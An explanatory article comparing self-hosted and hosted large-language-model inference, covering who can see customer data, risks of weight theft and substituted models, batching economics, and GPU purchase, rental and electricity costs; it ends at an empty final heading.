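# Self-hosting or buying access to large language models: costs, model theft and honest service

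## What are the ways to get answers from a large language model, and who must trust whom?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations use these models to summarise documents, write software and answer customers' questions. Some run a model themselves on machines they own or rent by the hour, which is called self-hosting. Most pay a provider to run the model on its servers and send back the answers, which is called hosted inference. Cost is the usual reason, but the choice also determines who can read the organisation's data, who could copy the model, and how easily a customer would notice if they were served a cheaper model than the one they paid for.

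### Weights, tokens and the two phases of an answer

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model's predictions are good. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it. Some current models have a trillion weights or more, including Large 4 from the French company Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At sixteen bits (two bytes) per weight, a trillion weights fill about two terabytes. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly eight or four, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. It can also make some answers worse, as OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many model hosts, warns its customers.

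Text enters and leaves a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, and providers usually quote prices per million tokens. Suppose a hospital wants a 90-word summary of a 600-word letter from a specialist. The letter comes to roughly 800 tokens and the summary to 120.

The server works in two phases. During prefill, it processes all 800 tokens of the letter at once and produces the first token of the summary. During decode, it generates the rest one at a time, feeding each new token back into the model to get the next, until the model produces an end-of-sequence token, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes. The hospital's summary therefore takes one prefill pass and about 120 decode steps. With a reasoning model, it takes many more decode steps, because the model generates a long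 run of intermediate "thought" tokens before the answer.

Most large models run on GPUs, processors that carry out many calculations in parallel. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that computing speed often limits the prefill phase, while memory speed limits the decode phase. At every decode step, the GPU fetches weights from memory again and performs only about two arithmetic operations per byte fetched, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). Most of its arithmetic units sit idle during the fetch, so providers process many customers' requests together. The server must also store intermediate results in a key-value cache, which grows with the combined length of the prompt and answer. Operators often run prefill and decode on separate servers.

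### Open-weight and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells only access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) sets out a finer scale. The most closed models are unavailable to outsiders. The next level is models that people can reach only through an app, followed by models with an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, meaning the customer supplies examples for further training but never receives the weights. For the most open models, the developer releases weights, training data and code without restrictions.

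Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training code and data, and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source. An organisation that only wants to run a model can do so without the training data, but it needs a licence that permits its intended use.

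Closed models are still better, though not by much. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Rankings change quickly. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that it ranked third on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Mozilla recorded that by 1 September closed models held the top four places on that index and open ones the next four. Customers usually have to buy access to the very best model, but they also have the option of running one themselves if they can accept a model that is a few months behind.

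### Six arrangements

The table lists the main ways an organisation's software can get answers from a model. "Idle hardware" means machines that are kept ready, at a cost, while no requests arrive.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the customer's data | Who pays for idle hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Same model through a cloud company | Cloud company or developer, depending on the service | Whichever company runs the model | The companies behind the service |
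| Independent host of open-weight models | Host (the weights are public) | Host | Host |
| Gateway or reseller | The provider behind it | Gateway and provider | The provider behind it |
| Self-hosting on rented GPUs | Customer, on the cloud company's machines | Customer; the cloud company controls the building and the machines | Customer, for every hour of rent |
| Self-hosting on owned GPUs | Customer | Customer | Customer |

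In the second row, cloud companies sell the same closed models on different terms. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs the models in its Bedrock service itself. AWS's *Data protection* explains that once a developer has delivered a model, Bedrock copies it into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts and answers. On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft handles the sale and the bill, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, operates the service. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, all the models are available on Anthropic's own infrastructure, and some, though not Fable or Mythos, are also available on Microsoft's Azure machines. Customers pay only for what they use, with no commitment.

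Under either Foundry option, Anthropic processes the prompts and can review content that its safety systems flag. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software engineers, quoted a Reddit user who said that a client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. One anonymous comment is weak evidence about banks in general, but the bank's worry does follow from Anthropic operating the service.

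Terms also change after a customer has signed up. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026) reported that, in a break with Bedrock's earlier practice, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them. AWS announced the same condition at the model's launch but has since dropped the sharing. AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS keeps prompts and outputs for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them, and that Anthropic does not receive them. Zero retention is available for the older Claude Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automated classifier flags, also for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

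Independent hosts such as DeepInfra also sell access to open-weight models. They download the public weights and charge for answers. Because they need no secret from the developer, several hosts can compete to serve the same model, and they may serve it at different levels of quantisation. DeepInfra alone sells several versions of Google's Gemma 4 31B, including an eight-bit version and a "turbo" version.

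A gateway such as OpenRouter passes customers' requests to hosts of this kind. It picks a provider at random for each request, favoring those that do better on price, speed, error rates and other measures, so two identical prompts can go to different companies. Both the gateway and the chosen provider handle the text. OpenRouter says that by default it does not store prompts or answers, with exceptions for child-abuse material and for certain endpoints that retain data to prevent abuse. It does keep metadata such as token counts. The providers follow their own policies, and OpenRouter's default setting allows ones that store data and may train on it. Customers can exclude these providers in the request or the account settings, but the exclusion relies on labels that OpenRouter describes as its "best knowledge" and not a definitive source.

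Self-hosting removes these intermediaries but leaves the customer to find the hardware. At eight bits per weight, the 31 billion weights of Gemma 4 31B take up about 31 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre GPU. Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per weight. By Ma and Patterson's figures for Nvidia's Rubin generation, a GPU has eight stacks of memory with at most 64 gibibytes each, or at most about 550 gigabytes in all. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill more than two such GPUs, and the key-value cache needs additional memory. A customer with one user would have to buy or rent the same minimum hardware as a customer with hundreds. The customer pays for rented machines even when nobody is sending requests, and has already paid for owned ones.

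### One letter by two routes

Suppose the hospital sends its letter to Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock. Before the first request, an administrator must change the account's retention setting to allow review by AWS, or Bedrock will reject the request. The hospital's software sends the letter over an encrypted connection. A server in AWS's accounts runs prefill on the 800 tokens, decodes the summary and returns it. The hospital pays for roughly 920 tokens and nothing more until the next letter. AWS keeps the letter and the summary for up to 30 days, in the region where the server processed them. If the hospital's rules forbid that, it can apply for an exemption, which AWS grants only to eligible customers, or choose a model that permits zero retention.

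Now suppose the hospital has bought GPUs and loaded an open-weight model onto them. The letter stays on the hospital's network, and prefill and decode work as before. The hospital's engineers decide whether to keep a log, and they know which file of weights they loaded and at what precision. But the hospital pays for the GPUs even when they sit idle between letters, and its engineers have to keep the machine running, protect it against intruders and install any corrected version of the model themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model has no way to make users adopt one.

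### Who trusts whom

In the Bedrock case, the hospital trusts AWS with its patients' data. AWS describes what it keeps and who may see it, but the hospital cannot watch the servers to confirm this. Customers must trust every company that handles their requests, so a gateway customer relies on the policies of both the gateway and whichever provider gets the request. Customers who rent GPUs have fewer companies to trust, but they must still trust the cloud company because it physically controls the machine.

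A customer also trusts that the advertised model wrote the answer. An API labels its output with a model's name, but a smaller or more heavily quantised model can return text that looks much the same under that name. The hospital in the example relies on AWS's claim that Fable 5.2 produced the summary. A shadow API is an unofficial reseller that claims to pass requests on to a well-known model, so its customers rely on a company that the model's developer may never have dealt with. Self-hosting mostly removes the need for this trust because the customer chooses and loads the weights itself, though it must still get them from a source it trusts.

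The developer of a closed model trusts every machine that holds the weights and everyone who controls those machines. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, but its weights are a file of perhaps a few terabytes. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and no one can recall it. Selling through more channels can mean keeping the file in more places. For example, AWS maintains a separate deployment account for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates, and the developer has no access to any of them. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers has fewer copies to guard, but a competitor can still train another model on the outputs that customers receive, a method known as distillation.

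## Why is a token cheaper when many customers share a server?

A provider pays for a server by the hour and sells its output by the token, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the server produces in an hour. A server produces far more tokens when it handles many requests at once, because it can use one reading of the model's weights to serve a hundred customers instead of one.

### The time and cost of one decode step

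In each decode step, the server adds one token to every answer in the batch, the set of requests it is processing together. The GPU does arithmetic and reads memory at the same time, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two.

Arithmetic time = 2 × batch × active weights ÷ arithmetic speed

Memory time = (bytes of weights + batch × context length × cache bytes per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

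The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight. Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token, and a "dense" model uses all of its weights for every token. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the GPU reads its memory.

The last part of the bracket is the key-value cache. To produce the next token, a model relates the newest token to all the earlier ones in the prompt and the answer, which together make up the context. This operation, called attention, uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer of the model. These lists don't change once computed, so the server keeps them in memory instead of recalculating them at every step. Customers share the model's weights, but each customer's text needs its own cache.

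Cost per token = hourly price of the hardware × step time in hours ÷ batch

A larger batch spreads each reading of the model's weights over more tokens, but every token still needs as much arithmetic and cache reading.

### A worked example

Suppose a dense model has 70 billion weights stored in eight bits each, which take up 70 gigabytes. It runs on two of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which have a combined memory bandwidth of 6.7 terabytes per second and rent for $2.74 an hour each. This idealised example assumes that the GPUs reach their rated speeds, exchange data instantly, spend no time on prefill and are never idle.

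With one customer and a very short text, the GPUs read 70 gigabytes per step, which takes 10.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than a hundredth of that time. The customer gets about 96 tokens per second, which cost about $15.90 per million.

Now suppose 64 customers share the server, each with 4,000 tokens of context. A model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per token. At one byte per number, the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token, or 0.66 gigabytes per customer. The GPUs must read 42 gigabytes of cache as well as the weights, so the step takes 60% longer than before. But it produces 64 tokens instead of one, and the cost falls to about $0.40 per million tokens.

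| Customers | Memory read per step | Step time | Tokens per second for each customer | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cache ignored) | 70 GB | 10.4 ms | 96 | $15.90 |
| 8 | 75 GB | 11.2 ms | 89 | $2.14 |
| 64 | 112 GB | 16.7 ms | 60 | $0.40 |
| 137 | 160 GB | 23.9 ms | 42 | $0.27 |

These costs hold only while the server is busy. If a hospital used the same two GPUs to summarise 1,000 letters a day at 120 tokens each, decoding one summary at a time would take about 21 minutes. Renting the GPUs for the whole day costs about $132, so the hospital would pay roughly $1,100 per million tokens, mostly for idle time.

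### What limits the batch

The table stops at 137 customers because the memory is then full. Two H100s hold 160 gigabytes, and the weights leave 90 for caches. If each customer had 40,000 tokens of context instead of 4,000, only 13 would fit.

Long contexts also limit how far sharing a server can lower the cost. In the example, reading one customer's cache costs about $0.15 per million tokens however many others share the server. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates a more extreme case for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights that needs about 360 kilobytes of cache per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the GPU must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every new token, which costs about $6 per million tokens at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts this cost to about a sixth.

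Arithmetic also limits the savings from sharing. If the caches are small enough to ignore, an H100 spends as long on arithmetic as on reading memory at a batch of about 300. Adding customers beyond that slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper. The 70-billion-weight server never reaches that point with 4,000-token contexts, because each extra customer adds more reading time than arithmetic time.

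Waits can become too long for customers before the server reaches either limit. A server can start each batch with whatever requests are ready instead of waiting for the batch to fill. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, compares this to a train timetable. A new batch leaves about every 20 milliseconds, so a request that just misses one gets its next token within about 40 milliseconds. Waits become long when requests arrive faster than the server can process them.

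*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured this on one H100 running Llama 3.1 8B, a small dense model. Each request had 512 input tokens of random text and 256 output tokens, and the GPU cost $6.98 an hour.

| Requests per second | Median wait for the first token | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | $7.60 |
| 10 | 0.05 s | $0.79 |
| 25 | 0.11 s | $0.37 |
| 50 | 0.42 s | $0.32 |
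| 100 | 2.56 s | $0.31 |

Raising the load from 1 to 25 requests per second cut the cost by 95%. Raising it from 25 to 100 saved another six cents but made the typical customer wait more than two seconds. Patil also tested a promise that 99% of requests would get their first token within 300 milliseconds and then take no more than 50 milliseconds per token. The highest tested rate that met this promise was 25 requests per second, at a cost 18% above the minimum. For Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model running on two GPUs at sixteen bits, meeting the same promise raised the cost by 91%.

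### Why mixture-of-experts models need more customers

Most of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, DeepSeek-R1 uses eight of the 256 experts in each layer, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the server must still keep all the weights in memory.

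The server also has to read most of the experts once several customers share a step, because their tokens go to different experts. If the router chose 8 of the 256 experts at random for each token, Erdil's formula gives the expected share of experts in use as 1 − (1 − 8/256)^batch. That is 3% for one customer and 87% for 64. With 64 customers, though, each expert processes only two tokens on average, so the server does very little work with each expert it reads.

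A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs a much larger batch to keep the arithmetic units busy. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* estimates that an H100 needs about 150 simultaneous users with a dense model and 4,700 with DeepSeek-R1, both at four bits per weight. Pope estimates only 2,000 to 3,000 for DeepSeek, but he assumes that the model uses 32 of its 256 experts for each token, not eight.

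A single machine with eight GPUs can't hold the caches of 4,700 users with long contexts, so large providers spread the experts over many machines. Each GPU then keeps a few experts and receives tokens for them from thousands of users. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for every eight GPUs in a test on 96 H100s. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* converts that speed into a cost of $0.26 per million tokens, against $21 on a single eight-GPU machine serving 16 users. Sixteen users is a light load, which favours the paper's argument for a chip aimed at small deployments. But even with 100 users, each getting a slow 6 tokens per second, the single machine costs $9.41 per million tokens, about 36 times as much as the cluster.

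### Why faster answers cost more

A provider can speed up answers by putting fewer customers in each batch. In the 70-billion-weight example, cutting the batch from 137 to 8 roughly doubles each customer's speed and makes each token eight times as expensive. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode mentions commercial "fast modes" that charge six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, and Pope attributes this mainly to batch size.

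Even a customer with the whole server can't get more than 96 tokens per second in the example, because the two GPUs need 10.4 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. More GPUs would shorten this, since each would read a smaller share. But they would have to combine their partial results in every layer, and each exchange takes a minimum time however little data it involves. Erdil assumes about 7 microseconds per exchange and 4 to start each calculation, with four of each per layer. For a model with 80 layers, that adds up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token. Adding GPUs doesn't reduce this time and makes the exchanges slower, so beyond a certain number of GPUs the answers slow down again.

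Erdil's full model combines arithmetic, memory reading and communication, then searches for the cheapest setup at each speed. It assumes that H100s cost $2 an hour and reach 70% of their rated arithmetic speed and 75% of their rated bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B at eight bits, the fastest setup uses 24 GPUs and gives one user 189 tokens per second. A more economical setup uses seven GPUs and a batch of 136, and gives each user 107 tokens per second at $0.27 per million tokens. Erdil chose this compromise by assuming that customers value a token in proportion to the third or fourth power of its speed, which roughly matched the prices and speeds on sale in 2024. The same method gives $1.31 per million for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, at 61 tokens per second.

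As a rule of thumb from the model, the top speed of a dense language model is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. A leading provider achieved 400 tokens per second with an 8-billion-weight model. Starting from that speed, the rule gives 135 tokens per second for 70 billion weights and 56 for 405 billion, both close to the best speeds then available on Nvidia hardware.

Two techniques improve the trade-off between speed and cost. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the large model's weights once can yield several tokens. This doesn't change the large model's output probabilities. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being accepted, Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B runs 66% faster at the same cost per token, and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. Without speculative decoding, Erdil's model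 could not reproduce the price and speed that the leading provider of Llama 3 70B already offered. The second technique, quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits, so the GPUs have fewer bytes to read. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens with sixteen-bit weights, $0.37 with eight-bit and $0.23 with four-bit, and speed also rises at each step.

### How far real servers fall short

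Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the same comparison of arithmetic and memory time to newer hardware. Its example is Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GPUs. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, tokens keep getting cheaper until about 870 customers share the rack. After that, the bottleneck is arithmetic, including the arithmetic for prefill, which the server does alongside decoding. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, attention needs much more arithmetic, so tokens stop getting cheaper at only 130 customers.

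Epoch AI checked its formulas against 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. The formulas overestimated the measured speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less on the runs with the highest output. They fit best when they assumed that the GPUs reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and that each token took a further 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time the GPUs spend exchanging data.

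If the two H100s in the example fell short by as much, serving 64 customers would cost about $1.44 per million tokens instead of $0.40. With Erdil's milder assumption of 75% of rated bandwidth, it would cost about $0.53. The real cost is probably between $0.53 and $1.44, since a pair of GPUs has less data to exchange than the larger systems in many benchmarks. The same inefficiencies also slow down a server with one customer, so in all three cases serving one customer alone costs about 40 times as much per token as serving 64 together.

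### Pooling uneven demand

A server can form a large batch only if many requests arrive at about the same time. Suppose an organisation averages two requests in progress, and requests arrive at random. To cover nearly all its peaks (three standard deviations above the average), it needs room for about six requests, three times its average load. A hundred such organisations together average 200 requests in progress. Their peaks mostly come at different moments, so a shared system needs room for about 242, only 1.2 times the average. The provider therefore buys less spare capacity per customer and fills larger batches.

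Pooling helps less when customers are all busy at the same hours. In a description of its own service, reprinted by Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek reports heavy use by day and light use at night. It runs the service on all its machines only at the daytime peak. A provider with customers in several time zones, or with other work for its GPUs at night, loses less to these quiet hours than a hospital with one server.

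Requests for different models can't share a batch either, so even a very large provider wastes capacity on unpopular models. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% of the 779 models on Alibaba's cloud service received just 1.35% of the requests but tied up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Models can take turns on a GPU, but this helps little if the GPU has to finish each answer before switching, because answers take a long time to generate. With 100 models that each receive one request every 27 seconds, and about 17 seconds of work per request, around 47 models are busy at any moment, so each GPU could serve fewer than three models on average. The paper's system, also called Aegaeon, can switch models partway through an answer and supports up to seven per GPU. When Alibaba tried it on a few dozen models, the number of GPUs fell from 1,192 to 213. An organisation that hosts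 one rarely used model has no other models to run while its GPUs are idle.

The advantage of size levels off. Pope estimates that a system running DeepSeek at an efficient batch size produces about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of the worldwide traffic Google had reported for its Gemini models. A mid-sized provider with that much demand for one model can get most of the savings from batching, so it can compete with much larger companies on cost. Few ordinary organisations have nearly that much demand. The system would produce all of the hospital's 1,000 daily summaries in about one second.

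## What do the hardware and the electricity cost?

A server must hold all of a model's weights before it can answer any requests, so the model's size sets the minimum hardware cost. Electricity costs much less than the GPUs.

### How much memory a model needs

Memory for weights in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The later H200 has 141, the B200 about 180 and the B300 up to 288. Companies usually sell these GPUs in servers of eight. A high-end gaming card such as the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes.

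| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Smallest practical server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | One gaming card |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62 GB | 31 GB | 16 GB | One gaming card at 4 bits, one H100 at 8 bits |
| The 70-billion-weight example | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | One H100 at 4 bits, two at 8 bits |
| Mistral Large 4 (1 trillion) | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Eight H100s at 4 bits, eight B200s at 8 bits |
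| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Eight B300s at 4 bits |

The last column leaves some room for the key-value cache. Eight B200s have about 1,440 gigabytes in total, which is just enough to hold Kimi K3 at four bits but leaves almost no memory for customers' text. Eight B300s would have about 900 gigabytes left. At eight bits, Kimi K3 needs two servers with eight B300s each.

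### From purchase price to hourly cost

Most makers of GPU servers quote prices only on request. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives median asking prices from vendors that publish them. A complete server with eight H100s costs $324,438 new or $246,000 refurbished, and one with eight B300s costs $544,280. Buyers may pay less, and asking prices vary widely between vendors, from $399,999 to $682,000 for eight B300s. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, which sells AI hardware.

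To compare a purchase with rent, a buyer can spread the price over the hours the machine will last and add the running costs.

Hourly cost = price ÷ hours of life + finance + electricity + space + repairs

The table shows the cost per GPU under illustrative assumptions: the GPU lasts four years and has no resale value, interest is 8% on an average debt of half the price, electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, data-centre space costs $150 a month per kilowatt, and repairs cost 5% of the price each year. An eight-GPU server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 14 with B300s, and cooling adds a fifth to the power draw.

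| Cost per GPU-hour | H100, new | H100, refurbished | B300, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $1.16 | $0.88 | $1.94 |
| Finance | $0.19 | $0.14 | $0.31 |
| Electricity | $0.23 | $0.23 | $0.32 |
| Space | $0.26 | $0.26 | $0.36 |
| Repairs | $0.23 | $0.18 | $0.39 |
| Total | $2.07 | $1.69 | $3.32 |

These totals leave out the cost of the engineers who look after the machine. All the costs except electricity stay the same when the GPUs are idle, and idle GPUs still draw some power.

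The least certain assumption is the machine's useful life. With three years instead of four, a new H100 costs $2.45 an hour, and with six years it costs $1.68. Investors have argued about how long the chips last because the assumed lifespan also affects cloud companies' reported profits. The short seller Michael Burry claimed in 2025 that large technology companies were assuming too long a life for their chips. So far the H100 has held its value better than such critics expected. Four years after its launch, sellers ask 76% of the new price for a refurbished server. But a refurbished machine may fail sooner than a new one, so the table probably understates its hourly cost.

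### What GPUs rent for

Rental prices are easier to find than purchase prices, but published figures differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, the rate used in the 70-billion-weight example, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. The article does not name the publisher of either series, so both are hard to check.

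Other figures have a known publisher. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, builds its index only from completed transactions, according to Markets Media. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's prices for early September. The research firm AIMultiple tracks advertised prices in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of H100 rents by length of contract. Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, raised its list prices on 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

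| Source of the price | What it measures | Date (2026) | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | One-year contracts, middle half of the range | April | $2.10–2.70 | – |
| Ornn, via 정 | Completed rentals | 7 September | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Nebius, via 钛媒体 | One company's on-demand list price | From 1 October | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| EconoTimes | Completed rentals, smaller clouds | 16 October | $2.74 | – |
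| EconoTimes | Advertised on-demand rates, median | 12–18 October | $3.53 | – |
| Sarı | Advertised on-demand rates, median | Early November | $3.92 | $7.99 |

At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 and the B200 at $9.52. It calls these prices "implied" but does not explain how they were calculated. Its H200 price of $6.88 is about 50% above Sarı's median for the same month, so these figures deserve less weight than the others.

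The hourly GPU rate makes a large difference to the cost. In the 70-billion-weight example with 64 customers, a million tokens cost $0.40 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. They would cost $0.57 at Sarı's advertised median and $0.34 on a one-year contract at $2.35. Eight B300s, the smallest server for Kimi K3, would cost about $75 an hour, or nearly $1,800 a day, at Sarı's on-demand median of $9.32 per GPU-hour.

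An expensive GPU can still be good value. The B300 reads its memory about 2.4 times as fast as the H100 and costs about 2.4 times as much at Sarı's on-demand medians. The B300 is better value for customers who commit for longer, because its median reserved rate is only 1.5 times as high ($5.02 against $3.26). Its purchase price is 1.7 times as high. It also has more than three times the memory, which leaves space for larger batches.

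### Why the measures disagree

Part of the gap comes from comparing asking prices with prices paid. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most providers set a fixed on-demand price and rarely change it, so when demand rises, their machines fill up before they raise the price. Large customers also negotiate privately, and most rental spending is on contracts that never appear on a price list. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100, which combines listed prices with surveys, fell slightly from $2.84 to $2.80, while the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35.

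A price index also depends on which sellers it includes and how it weights them. On 5 November the advertised price of an H200 ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, though the two machines may come with different processors, storage and networking. SemiAnalysis gives the largest cloud companies extra weight in its composite. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method for another index, excludes them. It averages individual listings and caps each provider at 25% of the total weight. Sarı instead takes the median across providers, so a company with hundreds of listings counts once.

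Customers pay less per hour if they commit for longer. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what data-centre operators earn each year per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave earned about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, while several five-year contracts paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. The contracts differed in date and equipment, so length does not explain the whole gap. But a long contract lets an operator borrow cheaply and removes the risk of idle machines, and some of that saving goes to the customer.

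Customers can also save money by renting spare machines at "spot" prices, though the provider can take the machines back at short notice. For GPUs of the H100's generation, Sarı found a typical discount of 46% in November. A hospital could use spot machines to summarise yesterday's letters overnight, restarting whenever it lost a machine, but it couldn't rely on them alone for doctors who need an answer straight away.

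In December 2026, S&P Global began publishing daily prices meant to make such comparisons easier. According to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026), the prices cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300, with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible machines. S&P gives each price per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. The series is only days old, and cloud companies and traders have not yet widely adopted it.

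### Rents rose in 2026

Until late 2025, a customer deciding between renting and buying could reasonably expect rents to fall. In SemiAnalysis' records, the price of a one-year H100 contract fell from $2.70–$3.40 per GPU-hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025. It then rose to $2.10–$2.70 by April 2026, although most people in the industry had expected it to fall further as Nvidia delivered the B200 and related chips, which do more work per dollar.

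SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from coding agents, open-weight models and image and video generation. Supply also tightened. The price of memory chips rose several-fold, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, so some operators postponed purchases. By March it was almost impossible to find an H100, H200 or B200 to rent for any length of time. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this account because it helps AI companies find GPUs and sells data about the market, but other sources also show prices rising. The investor Tunguz wrote that Ornn's price for the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. By September it was $6.75.

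The rise was uneven. Ornn's H100 price rose 22% in the month to 7 September, but moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 during that month. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of servers. EconoTimes' implied price for the B300 fell 5.7% in the week to 28 November, while those for the H100, H200 and B200 rose. It is too early to tell whether the shortage is ending or only easing for some chips.

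Customers who rented GPUs by the hour in late 2025 while waiting for prices to fall would have faced higher prices or found no GPUs available, while those who bought H100s or signed long contracts would have gained. The same commitment would lose money if rents now fell, so the 2026 figures don't support either the old advice to wait or a rush to buy. Buyers can test their plans against a wide range of rents, such as $1.70 to $4.50 an hour for an H100.

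Token prices have fallen while GPU rents have risen. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that lasting profits are unlikely any time soon. A higher rent per GPU-hour doesn't necessarily raise the cost per token, because a provider can use faster GPUs, smaller models or larger batches to produce more tokens in each hour.

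### Electricity's share of the cost

The two H100s in the running example account for a quarter of an eight-GPU server's power, including their share of the processors, fans and networking. With cooling and electrical losses, they need about 3.06 kilowatts. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, that costs $0.46 an hour, about 8% of their $5.48 hourly rent. If electricity cost twice as much, it would come to 17% of the present rent. Providers normally include electricity in the hourly price.

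For whole data centres, the equipment and buildings also cost several times as much as the electricity. Drawing one megawatt constantly for a year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which cost about $1.3 million at the same price. That is 3% of the $40 million a year that CoreWeave earned per megawatt on short contracts and 14% of the lowest five-year rate. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the cost of building a gigawatt of AI data centre at about $50 billion. Spread over five years, that is $10 million a year per megawatt.

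### Energy per answer and per million tokens

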